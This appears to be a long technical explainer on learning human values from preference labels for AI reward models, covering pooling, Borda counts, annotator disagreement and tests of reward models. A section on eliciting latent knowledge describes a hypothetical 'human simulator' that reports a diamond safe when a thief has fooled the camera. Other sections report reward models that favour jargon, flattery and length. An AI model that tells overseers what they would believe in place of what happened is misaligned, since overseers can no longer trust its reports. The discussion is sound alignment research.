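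The ranking is reversed because choice probabilities level off as preferences get stronger. If the minority valued B 60 units more than A instead of 6, they would pick B only slightly more often, since they already pick it 99.8% of the time, but the average difference in B's favour would rise from 0.6 to 22.2.

Nobody in this group has a preference of 0.29. *Distortion of AI Alignment* (Gölz, Haghtalab and Yang, 2025) describes such a reward model as representing a "mythical user". A group whose members all preferred A by 0.29 would also choose A 57% of the time, so no number of anonymous labels on this pair can distinguish the two groups.

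### Comparing one person's units with another's

The average of 0.6 in B's favour is meaningful only if a unit of value is the same size for everyone. Labels can't confirm this, because they show rewards only relative to the size of each person's own errors. The minority may value B 6 units more than A and make errors as large as the majority's, or value B only 3 units more and make errors half as large. In the second case, the average is 0.6 × 3 − 0.4 × 3 = 0.6 in A's favour. Everyone's choice probabilities are the same in both cases, so even unlimited labels, each identified by annotator, could not tell us which is true.

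Pooling gives more weight to the values of annotators who choose more consistently. Suppose half the annotators value A 1 unit more than B, and the other half value B 1 unit more than A. The first half choose much more consistently, with a reliability β of 3, compared with 0.5 for the second half. The average difference in value is zero, but A is chosen in 67% of the pooled labels.

Developers can adopt a convention to make different people's utilities comparable. Gölz and colleagues, for example, give everyone the same β and assume that all utilities lie between 0 and 1. Developers could also stretch each person's rewards to fill the same range, but this would give someone who barely cares about the topic as much influence as someone whose health depends on it. Asking people how strongly they prefer an answer has a similar problem, since two people may describe equally strong preferences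 differently.

Some ways of combining people's rewards make even less sense with comparison data. For instance, a developer can't use comparison labels alone to find the answer that is best for the worst-off annotator, because adding 100 to all of one annotator's rewards could change who is worst off without changing any labels. Shirali, Nasr-Esfahany and colleagues (2025), in *Direct Alignment with Heterogeneous Preferences*, prove that, under weak conditions, only a weighted sum of people's rewards avoids this kind of problem. They weight everyone equally, but accept that a policymaker might reasonably give disadvantaged people more weight.

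### Why pooled labels produce a Borda count

*Distributional Preference Learning* (Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell, 2023) uses the term "hidden context" for anything that affects a label but isn't an input to the reward model, such as the annotator's identity or the instructions they followed.

Suppose a chatbot advises American students on applying to college. Most of its users come from high-income families and would rather not read about Pell Grants, which help low-income students pay for college. Leaving the information out is worth 1 unit to 80% of users, and including it is worth 50 units to the other 20%. Including it is better by 9.2 units on average, but if users choose without error, 80% of the labels will favour leaving it out.

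With more than two options, Siththaranjan and colleagues prove that pooled Bradley–Terry training ranks options by their Borda count, named after a voting rule. An option's Borda count is the probability that a randomly chosen annotator picks it over a randomly chosen alternative. The proof is short. Let p(a, c) be the share of pooled labels that favour a over c, let s(a) be a's fitted score, and suppose annotators compare every pair equally often. The loss is lowest where its derivative with respect to each score is zero, which means that for every option a,

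Σ 1 / (1 + exp(−(s(a) − s(c)))) = Σ p(a, c), where both sums run over every other option c.

The left side is the number of wins the model predicts for a if it meets each alternative once, and the right side is the average number it actually gets. If a has a higher score than b, the model predicts that a will beat each third option more often than b does and will beat b more than half the time. So a has more predicted wins than b, and therefore more actual wins. Options with equal scores have equal wins by the same reasoning, so the scores and the Borda counts give the same order.

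If annotators choose without error, an option's Borda count depends only on its position in each person's ranking. A strong preference for one option over the next counts the same as a slight one. This is why the low-income students have so little influence.

Siththaranjan and colleagues show that the Borda count ranks options by their average value if people's deviations from the average are independent across options and follow the same reasonably regular distribution for every option. Small, unsystematic differences in taste might satisfy this condition, but an answer that sharply divides people would not. Siththaranjan and colleagues also prove that no method can always recover the ranking by average value from anonymous comparisons.

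Shirali and colleagues give an example with summaries of different lengths, for three equally common types of people:

| | Short | Medium | Long |
|---|---|---|---|
| First type | 0 | 1 | 4 |
| Second type | 4 | 1 | 0 |
| Third type | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| Average | 1.33 | 1 | 1.33 |

Medium summaries have the lowest average value but the highest Borda count, because they win 50.3% of their comparisons with each alternative. The reward model ranks them first, though by only about 0.01. The pooled choices in this example pass the cycle test exactly, so the misfit can't be detected from them.

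The Borda count also depends on how often annotators see each alternative. In another example from Shirali and colleagues, two types of people have average rewards of 4.5, 5 and 4 for three answers. Raising the third answer's share of the sampled answers from 2% to 4% moves the first answer above the second, although nobody's values have changed. Shirali and colleagues also estimated rewards for the response options to 1,519 questions from Pew Research Center surveys. Changing how often each option appeared could alter the Borda ranking for 20% of the questions, and shifting 23% of the sampling probability was enough in half of those cases. These calculations used survey answers, so they don't show how often real reward models are affected.

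Borda counts also give annotators a reason to misreport. Someone who wants A to win and regards B as its main rival can help A by picking a much worse answer over B.

### Detecting disagreement without names

Siththaranjan and colleagues tested the effect of hidden context on a public dataset from Anthropic. Annotators were instructed to pick the more helpful answer in half of the comparisons and the less harmful one in the other half. The researchers trained reward models on each half separately and on both together, and the combined data didn't show which instruction applied to each comparison.

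They then scored pairs of answers to jailbreaks, which are prompts designed to trick a chatbot into giving a harmful answer. One answer in each pair was safe and the other was harmful:

| Training labels and method | Harmful answer scored higher | Correct predictions of helpfulness labels |
|---|---|---|
| Helpfulness only, standard | 52.4% | 72.6% |
| Harmlessness only, standard | 3.7% | 49.5% |
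| Both, standard | 25.1% | 68.2% |
| Both, distributional, average score | 32.1% | 66.2% |
| Both, distributional, cautious score | 13.4% | 66.2% |

The last two rows use their proposed remedy, distributional preference learning, which gives each answer a range of possible scores instead of one number. The version in the table assigns a probability to each of several fixed scores. A second version uses a bell curve with mean μ and standard deviation σ, and predicts that annotators pick a over b with probability

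Φ((μ(a) − μ(b)) / √(σ(a)² + σ(b)²)),

where Φ converts a number of standard deviations into a probability. Disagreement about an answer should widen its range. The cautious score is the first percentile of the range, so an answer that is helpful by one standard and terrible by the other scores badly. Using it roughly halved the jailbreak rate compared with the standard model, at a cost of 2 percentage points in predicting helpfulness.

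The ranges also showed that something was missing from the combined data. In the bell-curve version, differences between answers accounted for 89% of the variation in scores for the helpfulness labels and 77% for the harmlessness labels, but only 53% for the two sets combined.

This is good evidence that the method can detect a large, known conflict between instructions, but it is less clear that it can measure how people's values differ. In the 60–40 example, the bell-curve version could explain the 57% with a mean difference of 0.18 and a combined standard deviation of 1, or with a difference of 1.8 and a deviation of 10. Either way, it puts A's mean above B's, although B's true average is higher. More options would narrow the possibilities, but only by relying on the assumed shape of the curves. Siththaranjan and colleagues leave open when the method recovers the true distribution. Most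 practical methods minimise an average loss over anonymous labels, and Shirali and colleagues prove that no such method can reliably estimate how much people's reward differences vary.

### How much average value pooling can lose

Gölz and colleagues measure how bad the consequences can be with a quantity called distortion. It is the best achievable average utility divided by the average utility of a method's choice, in the worst case over all possible populations.

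Suppose β is 5, so someone who values one answer at 1 and another at 0 picks the better one 99.3% of the time. Just under 20% of annotators value answer A at 1 and every other answer at 0. The rest value A at 0 and every other answer at 0.1. A's average utility is about 0.20, compared with 0.08 for each of the others. But the sizes of the groups and the strengths of their preferences balance, so every pair of answers splits 50–50. If each annotator labels only one pair, the labels contain no information about which answer is A, and no method can do better than guess. With many answers to choose from, a method will usually pick another answer, which has about 40% of A's average utility.

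No method can guarantee a distortion below about β/2 when each person labels one pair. For large β, the distortion of standard RLHF can reach about β even with no limit on how far the language model moves from its starting point. With a limit, it can grow exponentially with β. The limit can force a choice between two answers that annotators rarely compared directly and whose scores mostly reflect comparisons with some third answer.

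An alternative, Nash learning from human feedback, achieves the best possible guarantee. It searches for a language model whose answers win at least half the time against those of any other permitted model, so it doesn't need to fit one score to each answer. This makes better use of the labels, but it doesn't reveal anyone's values, and it would still select A in the 60–40 example.

### What a second label from the same person adds

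A developer can learn more by recording which labels came from the same person. If everyone in the 60–40 example labelled the pair twice, choosing independently each time, each person's two picks would match 94% of the time. In a group who all preferred A by 0.29, they would match 51% of the time. To calculate the match rate, the developer only needs to know which picks came from the same person.

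Shirali and colleagues use linked labels to estimate how much the reward difference varies between people, then correct DPO for that variation. The correction is approximate. In the 60–40 example, it would correctly put B ahead, but by about 1.3, which is twice the true average.

They also describe an exact method, which uses a panel with one annotator of each type and keeps only the comparisons on which the whole panel agrees. Under the Bradley–Terry model, the odds that a unanimous panel picks A rather than B are exp(the sum of its members' reward differences). In the 60–40 example, a panel of three majority and two minority annotators has a sum of 3 × 3 − 2 × 6 = −3, and dividing by five gives the correct average of −0.6. But such a panel would agree on only about one in 9,000 comparisons.

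Methods that train the language model directly on the labels cannot avoid this waste. Shirali and colleagues prove that, with more than three types of people, any such method that is certain to find the right answer with unlimited data must discard every comparison on which the panel disagrees. They suggest that developers who can identify the types estimate a reward model for each and average the results.

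### Modelling annotators separately

The most direct solution is to fit a separate reward model for each annotator. With unlimited labels, this determines the person's reward differences, in units of their own errors, among all the answers that their comparisons connect. But this takes many labels. To estimate a majority member's preference of 3 to within about 1 unit by asking about the same pair repeatedly, a developer would need roughly 90 labels from that person. Estimating a minority member's preference of 6 that precisely would take roughly 1,600, because that person rarely picks A.

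Reward models make this easier by generalising between answers, but a final layer with 4,096 inputs still has 4,096 weights to learn for each person. *LoRe* by Bose, Xiong and colleagues (2025) uses a dataset of summaries with about 4,000 labelled pairs per worker, which might be enough to learn them. It also uses PRISM, with about four training examples per person.

One way to manage with fewer labels is to assume that people's preferences have something in common. *Uncertainty Quantification for Ranking with Heterogeneous Preferences* (2025) gives each person their own preference function but assumes that all these functions depend on the same few hidden features of the items. LoRe goes further and makes each person's reward a weighted average of a few shared components:

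reward for person i = w₁R₁ + w₂R₂ + … + w_B R_B.

Everyone shares the same components R, but each person i has their own weights w, which can't be negative and add up to one. Once the developer has learned the components from many people's labels, only the weights need to be learned for someone new.

With about four examples from each new person in PRISM, LoRe correctly predicted 71% of their held-back choices, while a single pooled model predicted 61%. The improvement was smaller for the summaries, at 66.7% against 64.3%, even with 50 labels from each new worker. In a simulation with very diverse preferences and nine labels per new person, LoRe predicted 93.3% and the pooled model 86.4%. However, the simulated people's rewards were weighted averages of ten reward models, which is the form LoRe assumes. Freedman (2026) reports in *Adaptive Pluralistic Alignment* that Shenfeld and colleagues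 needed as few as ten comparisons per new person with a similar method.

Ten comparisons can improve predictions without measuring someone's weights precisely. Different sets of components may also fit the choices equally well. Suppose the components are accuracy and warmth, and everyone puts at least 30% of their weight on each. A developer could replace them with one component that is 70% accuracy and 30% warmth, and another that is the reverse. Someone who had 70% of their weight on accuracy would now have all of it on the first component. Every prediction would stay the same, so a person's weights aren't a direct measure of what they value.

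Requiring the weights to add up to one also fixes the overall scale of each person's rewards. If two people have the same tastes but one chooses more carelessly, LoRe can't shrink the careless person's rewards to account for this, and may instead give that person a different mix of components. Freedman allows negative weights, so that people can dislike what others like, but still assumes everyone is equally reliable when fitting the model. Her method then ranks answers with each person's model and combines the rankings by voting. Voting avoids comparing the units of different people's rewards, but an ordinary majority vote ignores how much people care, and would choose A in the 60–40 example.

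Mixture models instead assume a few types of annotator. Fang and colleagues write the pooled probability of choosing A over B as the average of the types' Bradley–Terry probabilities, weighted by each type's share of the population. They call these models notoriously difficult to analyse.

One label per person on a single pair isn't enough to identify two types of annotator, because there are three unknowns (the size of the first type and each type's preference) but only one observed proportion. If each person labels the pair three times, the shares of people who choose A zero, one, two or three times provide three independent values, which are enough to determine the two types. In general, K types require 2K − 1 labels per person, assuming unlimited people, independent choices and real differences between the types. Labels on other pairs can sometimes replace repeats. But the developer has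 to assume the number of types, because with only three labels per person, a continuous spread of preferences could produce the same records as two types.

### What annotators disagree about

A difference in values could explain the 57%, but other explanations fit too. Everyone might value A 3 units more, while 84% click at random. Or all the annotators might share the same values, but 60% might take "better" to mean more thorough and 40% easier to read.

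Showing annotators the same pair twice would expose random clicking, because their two picks would match only 57% of the time instead of 94%. It wouldn't separate different values from different readings of the question, since both produce stable answers. A better test for that is to explain that "better" means the answer they would rather receive, and check whether they still disagree. Telling everyone to pick the more thorough answer wouldn't work, because people with different values would also agree if they followed the instruction. Questions with an undisputed answer would expose anyone who had misread the form.

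Some of the labels may also be forced picks from people with no preference. For example, the 57% could come from 15% of people who always pick A and 85% who toss a coin. *What Does Disagreement Mean?* (2026) argues that anonymous two-way labels can't separate such picks from real preferences, so a better estimation method won't help. It adds that letting people abstain would supply some of the missing information.

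Differences in attention are harder to separate from differences in values when both have the same cause. *Microeconometrics with Partial Identification* (2020) notes that the same unobserved characteristics can affect both what people prefer and which options they consider. For instance, when annotators compare two pieces of advice about a burn, nurses may be both more likely to notice a dangerous dose and more worried about safety. If the developer points out the dose to everyone and nurses and other annotators still disagree, the reason can't be that only the nurses noticed it.

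## Testing whether the model has learned more than the labels

Developers usually judge a reward model by its accuracy on held-out labels. This is a good check for overfitting, where a model memorises its training data and does badly on new pairs. But if two explanations predict the same picks, they get the same score, so held-out accuracy can't distinguish them.

A model can predict recorded choices well without recovering the values behind them, which aren't in the records. Suppose a shop uses a summer of sales, with no record of the temperature, to model how much its customers value each drink. The model may predict summer sales very well by giving cold drinks a high value, when customers only wanted them because it was hot. The shop can check the predicted sales against its till, but it can't check whether the numbers labelled "value" measure what customers value. If the shop's assumptions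 about how people choose were exactly right, a good fit would recover the values too, apart from ambiguities like the free constants. Otherwise, the shop may not discover the mistake until winter, when the model predicts too many sales of cold drinks.

Held-out accuracy can also hide differences between explanations that predict slightly different choices. Suppose the more accurate answer is also the longer one in 96% of pairs, and annotators pick the more accurate answer 75% of the time, whatever its length. A reward model that scores answers only on accuracy will predict 75% of the labels correctly, and one that scores them only on length will predict 73%. Despite this two-point gap, a language model trained on the length-based model would learn to write long answers whether or not they were accurate.

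Developers can use several other tests:

| Test | Procedure | Sign of failure |
|---|---|---|
| Find pairs where explanations disagree | Write down rival explanations of the labels, and collect picks on pairs where they predict different winners | The picks follow the rival explanation |
| Retrain from different starting points | Fit several reward models to the same labels, changing the random seed or the original language model | The reward models rank new answers differently |
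| Select answers for high reward | Generate many answers, keep the highest-scoring ones, and ask informed people to judge them without seeing the scores | Scores keep rising while people's judgements level off or get worse |
| Change one feature | Rewrite an answer so that only its length, tone or correctness differs, and compare the scores with informed people's picks | The score rises when people see no improvement, or doesn't rise when they do |

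In the example about length, only the 4% of pairs with a longer but less accurate answer can separate the two explanations. On those pairs, the accuracy model predicts 75% of picks and the length model 25%. Twenty such pairs would favour the right explanation about 99% of the time, but a developer sampling at random would need about 500 pairs to find twenty. This test also requires the developer to think of the rival explanation first. Retraining is useful partly because it can reveal disagreements nobody thought to look for.

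### Reward models that agree only on familiar answers

*Helping or Herding?* (2023) is an early example of the retraining test. The researchers trained five copies of the language model T5 from scratch at each of three sizes. The copies of each size differed only in their random seed, which determined their initial weights and the sample of text they saw. The researchers then fitted each copy to the same labels five times, again with different seeds, producing 25 reward models of each size for each task.

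On held-out labels, the largest of these reward models had nearly the same accuracy, averaging 71.4% for summaries of Reddit posts and 69.2% for replies in a conversation, with standard deviations of less than one percentage point. But when two reward models built on different copies of T5 each chose the best of 16 answers, they chose different ones more than half the time.

Some of those disagreements may be harmless, since the best two of 16 answers can be almost equally good. A bigger worry is that reward models built on other copies gave the chosen answers much lower scores than the model that chose them did. Some drop is inevitable, because the highest-scoring answer tends to have a positive error as well as a high true value. Suppose an answer's score is its true value plus an error, each with a standard deviation of 1. The highest-scoring of 16 answers will score about 2.5 above average,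 but its true value will be only about 1.25 above average. A second reward model with independent errors would score that answer about 1.25 above average, while one with identical errors would score it about 2.5 above. Reward models built on the same copy of T5 gave the chosen answers higher scores than models built on other copies did, so they probably shared errors that came from T5 and not from the labels.

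Averaging five reward models built on different copies improved the selection of summaries. In one comparison, a larger reward model rated the summaries selected by the average above ordinary ones 90% of the time, compared with 85.3% for those selected by a typical single reward model. But averaging can't remove errors that all the reward models share. In the conversation data, about 8% of preferred answers and about 8% of rejected answers were lists, so the labels showed no obvious preference for lists. After reinforcement learning with the combined reward model, roughly half the answers were lists, and the same happened with three of its five members used individually. Similarly, training with the combined reward model doubled the length of summaries, though the summaries annotators preferred were only slightly longer than those they rejected. Agreement between retrained reward models is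 therefore fairly weak evidence that annotators would agree with them.

The judges in these experiments were other models. A judge fitted to the same preference labels found fewer cases where training made answers worse, compared with PaLM 2, a Google model that had not seen those labels. Human judges can share errors with the labels too, so the judges need to be informed. If annotators chose "Sydney" because they didn't know Australia's capital, the same people would probably approve of "Sydney" again when judging high-scoring answers.

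### Values that come from the starting model

In *Reward Models Inherit Value Biases from Pretraining*, Christian, Thompson and colleagues (2026) compared reward models built on different companies' language models. They asked each reward model questions such as "What, in one word, is the greatest thing ever?" and recorded its score for every word or word fragment in its vocabulary. In earlier work, they had compared two reward models that one developer had fitted to the same preference data. The one built on Google's Gemma scored versions of "Love" highest, while the one built on Meta's Llama scored versions of "Freedom" highest.

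To find out whether this was a coincidence, they tested ten leading reward models with 54 versions of the question, half of which asked for the worst thing instead. They used lists of words that psychologists associate with agency, meaning individual achievement ("success", "skills"), or communion, meaning relationships with others ("friends", "love"). Llama-based reward models ranked agency words higher than Gemma-based ones did, and communion words lower. The pattern reversed when the question asked for the worst thing. The differences were of medium size, and the researchers found the same pattern in the word probabilities of the original language models from which the reward models were made.

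They then trained their own reward models with identical settings. With about 77,000 comparisons, the gap between the models built on Llama and Gemma narrowed only during about the first third of training. With a different dataset, it took roughly 100,000 comparisons to remove most of the gap, and both models still differed from one built on Alibaba's Qwen. Two reward models that another group had trained on over 630,000 comparisons also differed strikingly, possibly because that group's training method preserves more of the original language model.

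The annotators probably compared few answers that bear on whether love is greater than freedom. Where labels are sparse, the reward model's ranking depends on the language model it started from. If the same labels produce "Love" with one starting model and "Freedom" with another, neither ranking is good evidence of what the annotators value. One-word answers to a grand question are unusual, though, so these results don't show how much the starting model would affect a chatbot's everyday advice. Even if reward models with different starting models converge as the data grow, they may all be reproducing a mistake in the labels.

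### Changing one feature at a time

The annotator in the earlier example saw only pairs in which a confident wrong answer was paired with a plain correct one. Suppose confidence adds c to an answer's reward and correctness adds k. Under the Bradley–Terry model, picking the confident answer 70% of the time determines only that c − k is about 0.85. The values c = 0.85 and k = 0 fit these choices as well as c = 2.85 and k = 2.

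A developer can test what the reward model has learned by writing the two missing answers, a confident "Canberra" and a plain "Sydney". If the reward model scores a confident "Sydney" as highly as an otherwise identical "Canberra", it has not learned that correctness matters. If it scores "Canberra" higher, it passes, but it may have inherited this from the original language model. To learn whether the annotator cares about correctness, the developer also has to show the annotator the new pairs.

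Bharadwaj, Malaviya and colleagues (2025), in *Flattery, Fluff, and Fog*, tested both models and people this way for length, list formatting, jargon, vagueness and flattery. For each feature, they had a language model rewrite answers to contain more of it, then rewrite the results to remove it. They compared the two rewrites with each other, rather than with the original, which reduces the risk that other effects of rewriting explain the difference. Three people judged each of 100 pairs per feature, and the researchers compared the majority's choice with the scores of four reward models, all trained on the same public preference dataset.

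Across the five features, the reward models disagreed with the majority on 39.4% of pairs. They disagreed on more than half the pairs for jargon and vagueness, usually because they scored the version with more jargon or vagueness higher. They disagreed on only about 15% of pairs for lists, because people also liked the lists.

The training labels favoured jargon only slightly. In a sample of 2,500 training pairs, when only one answer had jargon, annotators chose it 54.4% of the time. This may be because experts use more jargon, so in ordinary answers it tends to accompany useful content. In the rewritten pairs, people see jargon without any extra expertise. A reward model that had learned to score the jargon itself would still predict many ordinary labels correctly.

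The 39.4% figure should be read with some caution because people chose the flattering version about half the time. If many of those pairs were close calls, the majority vote of three people would be almost random, and even a perfect model of people's preferences would often disagree with it. Changing only one feature of an answer is also difficult. In one of the researchers' examples, the longer answer about exercise adds that people should do at least 30 minutes a day, so someone who prefers it may want the extra information rather than the extra length.

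Bharadwaj and colleagues then tried to correct the reward models by training them on additional pairs, in which the annotators' preferred answer beat a version of the rejected answer rewritten to contain, for example, more jargon or more vague claims. The models' disagreement with people fell by 22.8 percentage points for vagueness and 17.1 for jargon, but rose from 12.6% to 17.3% for lists and from 40.6% to 44.4% for flattery. The average score on RewardBench, a standard accuracy test for reward models, hardly changed, so a developer who looked only at that score would have missed the large change in how the models treated vague answers. In Wu's experiment with randomly reversed labels, accuracy also barely fell as the gaps in reward shrank.

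The researchers also tested GPT-4o, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude 3.7 Sonnet as automated judges. The models chose the flattering answer about 75–85% of the time. Newer models may behave differently, but developers should check whether a language model favors flattering answers before using it in place of informed people.

### Turning labels into readable principles

Instead of testing features they already suspect, developers can search the labels for patterns and describe them in words. Findeis, Hüllermeier and colleagues (2024), in *Inverse Constitutional AI*, look for a short list of principles, which they call a constitution, that lets a language model reproduce the annotators' choices. Their method has five steps:

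1. A language model reads each pair and its label, and proposes principles that might explain the choice, such as "select the more polite output".
2. A program groups similar principles together.
3. It keeps one principle from each group at random.
4. A language model applies each remaining principle to the pairs, deciding which answer it favours or whether it is irrelevant.
5. The program discards principles that rarely apply or don't help to predict the labels, and keeps those with the largest surplus of correct over incorrect predictions.

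They tested this on a set of human comparisons, using 65 pairs to write each constitution and another 65 to test it. A language model following the constitution agreed with the labels about as often as one asked to choose the better answer. The researchers then reversed every label and repeated the process. The language model agreed with 27% of the reversed labels without a constitution and 66% with one.

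This is impressive as data compression, but none of the annotators held the values in the second constitution. The researchers created the labels for that constitution by reversing the annotators' choices. A constitution can therefore be readable and predict new labels reasonably well without describing anybody's values.

Another problem is that a principle's wording can add a judgment that the labels don't support. In two large datasets, the principle of choosing a response that "is overly lengthy and lacks brevity" predicted about 57% of the choices it applied to. Few annotators would say they wanted overly long answers. "Choose the more thorough answer" might predict many of the same choices, and it sounds like a respectable value. The labels can support the claim that longer answers tend to win, but the word "overly" came from the language model that wrote the principle.

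Selecting the pairs carefully doesn't necessarily help. Findeis and colleagues wanted to explain why annotators born in one region liked the model Mistral 7B, so they took 30 pairs in which these annotators had chosen its answer. The resulting constitutions suggested that the annotators preferred concise answers. But because Mistral 7B won every selected pair, any distinctive trait of its answers would have predicted the choices. The researchers warn that their principles may not be the ones annotators used, that several constitutions may fit the choices equally well, and that people could pick among them to support prejudices about a group.

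In *What's In My Human Feedback?*, Movva, Milli and colleagues (2026) identify how the answers differ before they use the labels. They convert each answer into a list of numbers that summarises its meaning, and subtract one answer's list from the other's. They then train a sparse autoencoder, a small neural network that describes each difference using a few features from a fixed set. They used 32 features per dataset, about four of which were active in a typical pair. A language model names each feature from examples, and the researchers check that the name fits other pairs. Finally, they estimate how much each feature changes an answer's chance of winning, after allowing for length.

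This order lets them separate what a dataset could reveal from what annotators chose. If the answers being compared never differ in how much they emphasise the environment, no number of labels can show whether annotators care about it. PRISM's answers, collected from 21 language models, differ mostly in style, tone and willingness to engage with a topic. Community Alignment's designers asked one model for answers with diverse values, and more of those answers differ in content, such as whether they mention environmental issues.

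Across seven datasets, the features achieved about two-thirds of a reward model's improvement over guessing. They also revealed conflicts between datasets. Refusing a request lowered an answer's chance of winning by 31 percentage points in Chatbot Arena votes, while engaging with a violent or illegal request lowered it by 14 points in Anthropic's dataset. Combining these datasets would train a reward model on contradictory preferences.

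The strongest pattern among the examples Movva and colleagues list is in Community Alignment, where answers that emphasised sustainability were 34 points less likely to win. The annotators may not care about the environment. Or they may care about it but think the advice didn't address their question, or expect eco-friendly options to cost more. Inferring a value from this pattern in the labels requires an annotator model. Movva and colleagues note that a feature may predict choices without causing them. Their method's numerical summaries are also unlikely to capture correctness, which would make a preference for correct answers hard to detect, so they left out questions with objective answers.

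Annotators' own explanations provide some support for the features. In 5,000 pairs where annotators had explained their choice, a language model judged that the explanation matched at least one active feature 60.4% of the time, compared with 33.3% for randomly chosen inactive features. This suggests that the features often describe something annotators noticed. It is weaker evidence of why they chose as they did, since people can give plausible reasons for choices they never made.

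Readable features can still be useful to a developer who doesn't know how they relate to annotators' values. Movva and colleagues changed the labels that penalised refusals in harmful examples from the Chatbot Arena data, and report a 37% gain in safety on a newer version of RewardBench without a loss in overall performance. The researchers, not the annotators, decided that some of the votes should not count.

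### Reporting the truth or predicting the annotator

A model could also pass many tests by predicting what people would say, even where they would be wrong. *Eliciting latent knowledge* (Christiano, Cotra and Xu, Alignment Research Center, 2021) illustrates this with an AI system that guards a diamond in a vault. The system predicts what a camera will show after each possible sequence of actions. People watch the predicted videos and choose the actions that seem to keep the diamond safe. But some actions might let a thief take the diamond and leave the camera showing a picture of it.

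To predict that picture correctly, the system must in some sense represent the theft. The researchers therefore consider training an additional part of the system, the reporter, to answer questions such as "Is the diamond still there?" People provide the training answers for simple cases where they can tell what happened. Two very different reporters would fit those answers:

- The direct translator takes what the system has worked out about the vault and puts it into human terms. When a thief has fooled the camera, it reports that the diamond is gone.
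- The human simulator works out what a person would conclude from the video and the actions. When a thief has fooled the camera, it reports that the diamond is safe.

The two reporters get identical scores if people answer every training question correctly, but the human simulator does better if people make mistakes. Suppose people mislabel 5% of the training cases and both reporters work perfectly. The human simulator matches every label and the direct translator matches 95%, so a developer who chose the reporter that matched more held-out labels would pick the wrong one.

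The same problem could arise with reward models. If annotators overrate confident medical advice, a reward model that predicts their approval will fit the labels better than one that correctly predicts whether the advice would help.

Better labels reduce the problem but may not remove it. Christiano and colleagues consider having one person operate the vault and try to fool the others, then label what really happened. This would expose a reporter that simulated an ordinary observer, but not one that simulated an extremely careful person who checks for every trick a human could think of. That reporter would still fail if the system found a trick that relied on physics unknown to humans. Giving people AI assistants would extend what they understand, but a reporter could then simulate an assisted person.

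Another idea is to reward reporters whose answers vary more with the system's internal state, since a simulated observer would keep saying that all was well. The Alignment Research Center's *ELK prize results* describes how a reporter could earn this reward without reporting what had happened. It could use the internal state as a source of randomness to choose among stories that a human would find consistent with the video.

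These arguments show only that a training method could produce the human simulator. Christiano and colleagues look for the worst case, and they find it plausible that translating what the system has already learned would be the more natural solution. They also consider only questions with clear factual answers, such as whether the diamond is in the vault, which someone can eventually check by opening it. Nobody can check an annotator's values that directly. A developer can at best compare the model with the judgements of better-informed people, which a human simulator could also predict.

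### What a model that passes could still get wrong

Suppose a reward model for medical advice passes all of these tests. It gives the same rankings when the developer retrains it from different starting models, length, jargon and flattery don't affect its scores, and doctors approve of the answers it scores highest.

Tests can cover only a small part of what a chatbot might write. Twenty features that are each present or absent can combine in more than a million ways, and a reward model that handles each feature correctly alone may mishandle some combinations. If the developer tries 300 randomly chosen cases and finds no failure, the true failure rate could still be about 1%. Training may then push the language model towards the responses that the reward model misjudges.

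The reward model could predict the doctors' choices perfectly without identifying their reasons. Suppose the doctors consistently choose a gentle, incomplete reply to a frightened patient over a blunt, complete one. They may think comfort matters more than detail, or they may want the patient to have every detail but assume another doctor will provide the rest at an appointment. Both explanations fit all their choices. But if the chatbot were the patient's only source of advice, doctors who put comfort first would still want the gentle reply, while those who had counted on another doctor would want the complete one.

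## Collecting evidence that narrows the possibilities

To find out why the doctors choose the gentle, incomplete reply, a developer can add a sentence to the instructions saying that the patient will get no other advice, then see which doctors switch to the complete reply. The sentence takes almost no effort to add, but it works only if the doctors believe it and keep it in mind as they choose.

### Varying the situation

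Most of the theory about this concerns people who act over many steps, whose choices mix what they want now with what they want later. Cao and colleagues prove that behaviour in one environment can't separate the two. Let π(a|s) be the probability that someone takes action a in state s, λ the amount of noise in their choices, γ their discount rate, and T(s′|s, a) the probability that the action leads to state s′. Then for any function v whatsoever, the reward

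r(s, a) = λ log π(a|s) + v(s) − γ Σ T(s′|s, a) v(s′)

reproduces the behaviour exactly. Here v(s) is the value of being in state s, counting everything that follows, and the behaviour puts no restriction on it.

A student who chooses each morning between studying and resting shows how a second environment helps. Let d be how much more they enjoy studying than resting today, and b how much better tomorrow is if they study. With λ equal to 1, the log-odds of studying are d + γb. If γ is 0.5 and the student studies 73% of the time, the log-odds are 1. The student may enjoy studying more than resting (d = 1, b = 0), or may enjoy it less but want the results (d = −1, b = 4). A more patient student with the same values, whose γ is 0.9, studies 93% of the time. This student's log-odds are 2.6, and only d = −1 and b = 4 fit both students.

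Cao and colleagues prove a general version. Two people share a reward function and choose with the assumed kind of noise, but differ in their discount rates or in what their actions lead to. An observer who knows these differences can recover the reward up to one added constant, provided the two environments are "value-distinguishing". This means that the equation

w(s) − γ Σ T(s′|s, a) w(s′) = w̃(s) − γ̃ Σ T̃(s′|s, a) w̃(s′)

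holds for every state and action only if w or w̃ is the same in all states. (The tildes mark the second person's environment.) The proof writes the formula for r once for each person and sets the two versions equal. The reward cancels, which leaves equations for the two people's state values. Any two solutions differ by a pair of functions that satisfies the condition above, so the equations fix at least one person's values up to a constant, and the formula then gives the reward.

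With 10 states and 4 actions, there are 40 equations for 20 unknown values, but some of the equations may be redundant. Rolland, Viano and colleagues (2022), in *Identifiability and Generalizability from Multiple Experts in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, turn the condition into one that a computer can check. With n states, the observer can recover the reward up to a constant exactly when 2n − 1 of the equations (19 in this example) are independent.

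They also describe a case where no number of people is enough. If part of the situation changes regardless of what anyone does, as the weather does, someone who starts to value every sunny day 100 more will behave exactly as before. The free constant for each prompt in a comparison dataset is a similar case, since annotators don't choose the prompts. The reward is easier to identify if it is assumed to be a weighted sum of a few chosen features, but then the developer has to choose the right ones.

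The environments also need to differ by a reasonable amount. If the second student's γ were 0.51, the true log-odds would be 1.04. An observer who measured 1.06 would infer that b is 6 instead of 4. With a γ of 0.9, the same error of 0.02 would change the inferred b by only 0.05.

Amin and Singh (2016), in *Towards Resolving Unidentifiability in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, distinguish two kinds of ambiguity about the reward of a person who always acts optimally. One is about how to write the reward down, such as where to set its zero and which units to use. The other remains because the experiment was uninformative, and they prove that a small number of well-chosen environments can remove it if the experimenter is free to decide what each action leads to.

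Gambles illustrate why a few experiments may be enough. Suppose someone who never errs prefers A to B and B to C. The experimenter can offer B for certain against an even chance of A or C. If the person takes B, then B is worth more than the midpoint between C and A, and the next gamble can raise the chance of A to 75%. Each choice halves the remaining range, so ten choices locate B to within a thousandth of the distance from C to A. This assumes that people judge gambles by their average reward, but they are often bad with probabilities. The experiments also never rule out a constant reward.

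For annotators, changing the environment usually means changing who will read the answer or what the reader will do with it. Each new condition needs its own labels, and the developer must assume that the annotator's values and way of choosing stay the same across conditions.

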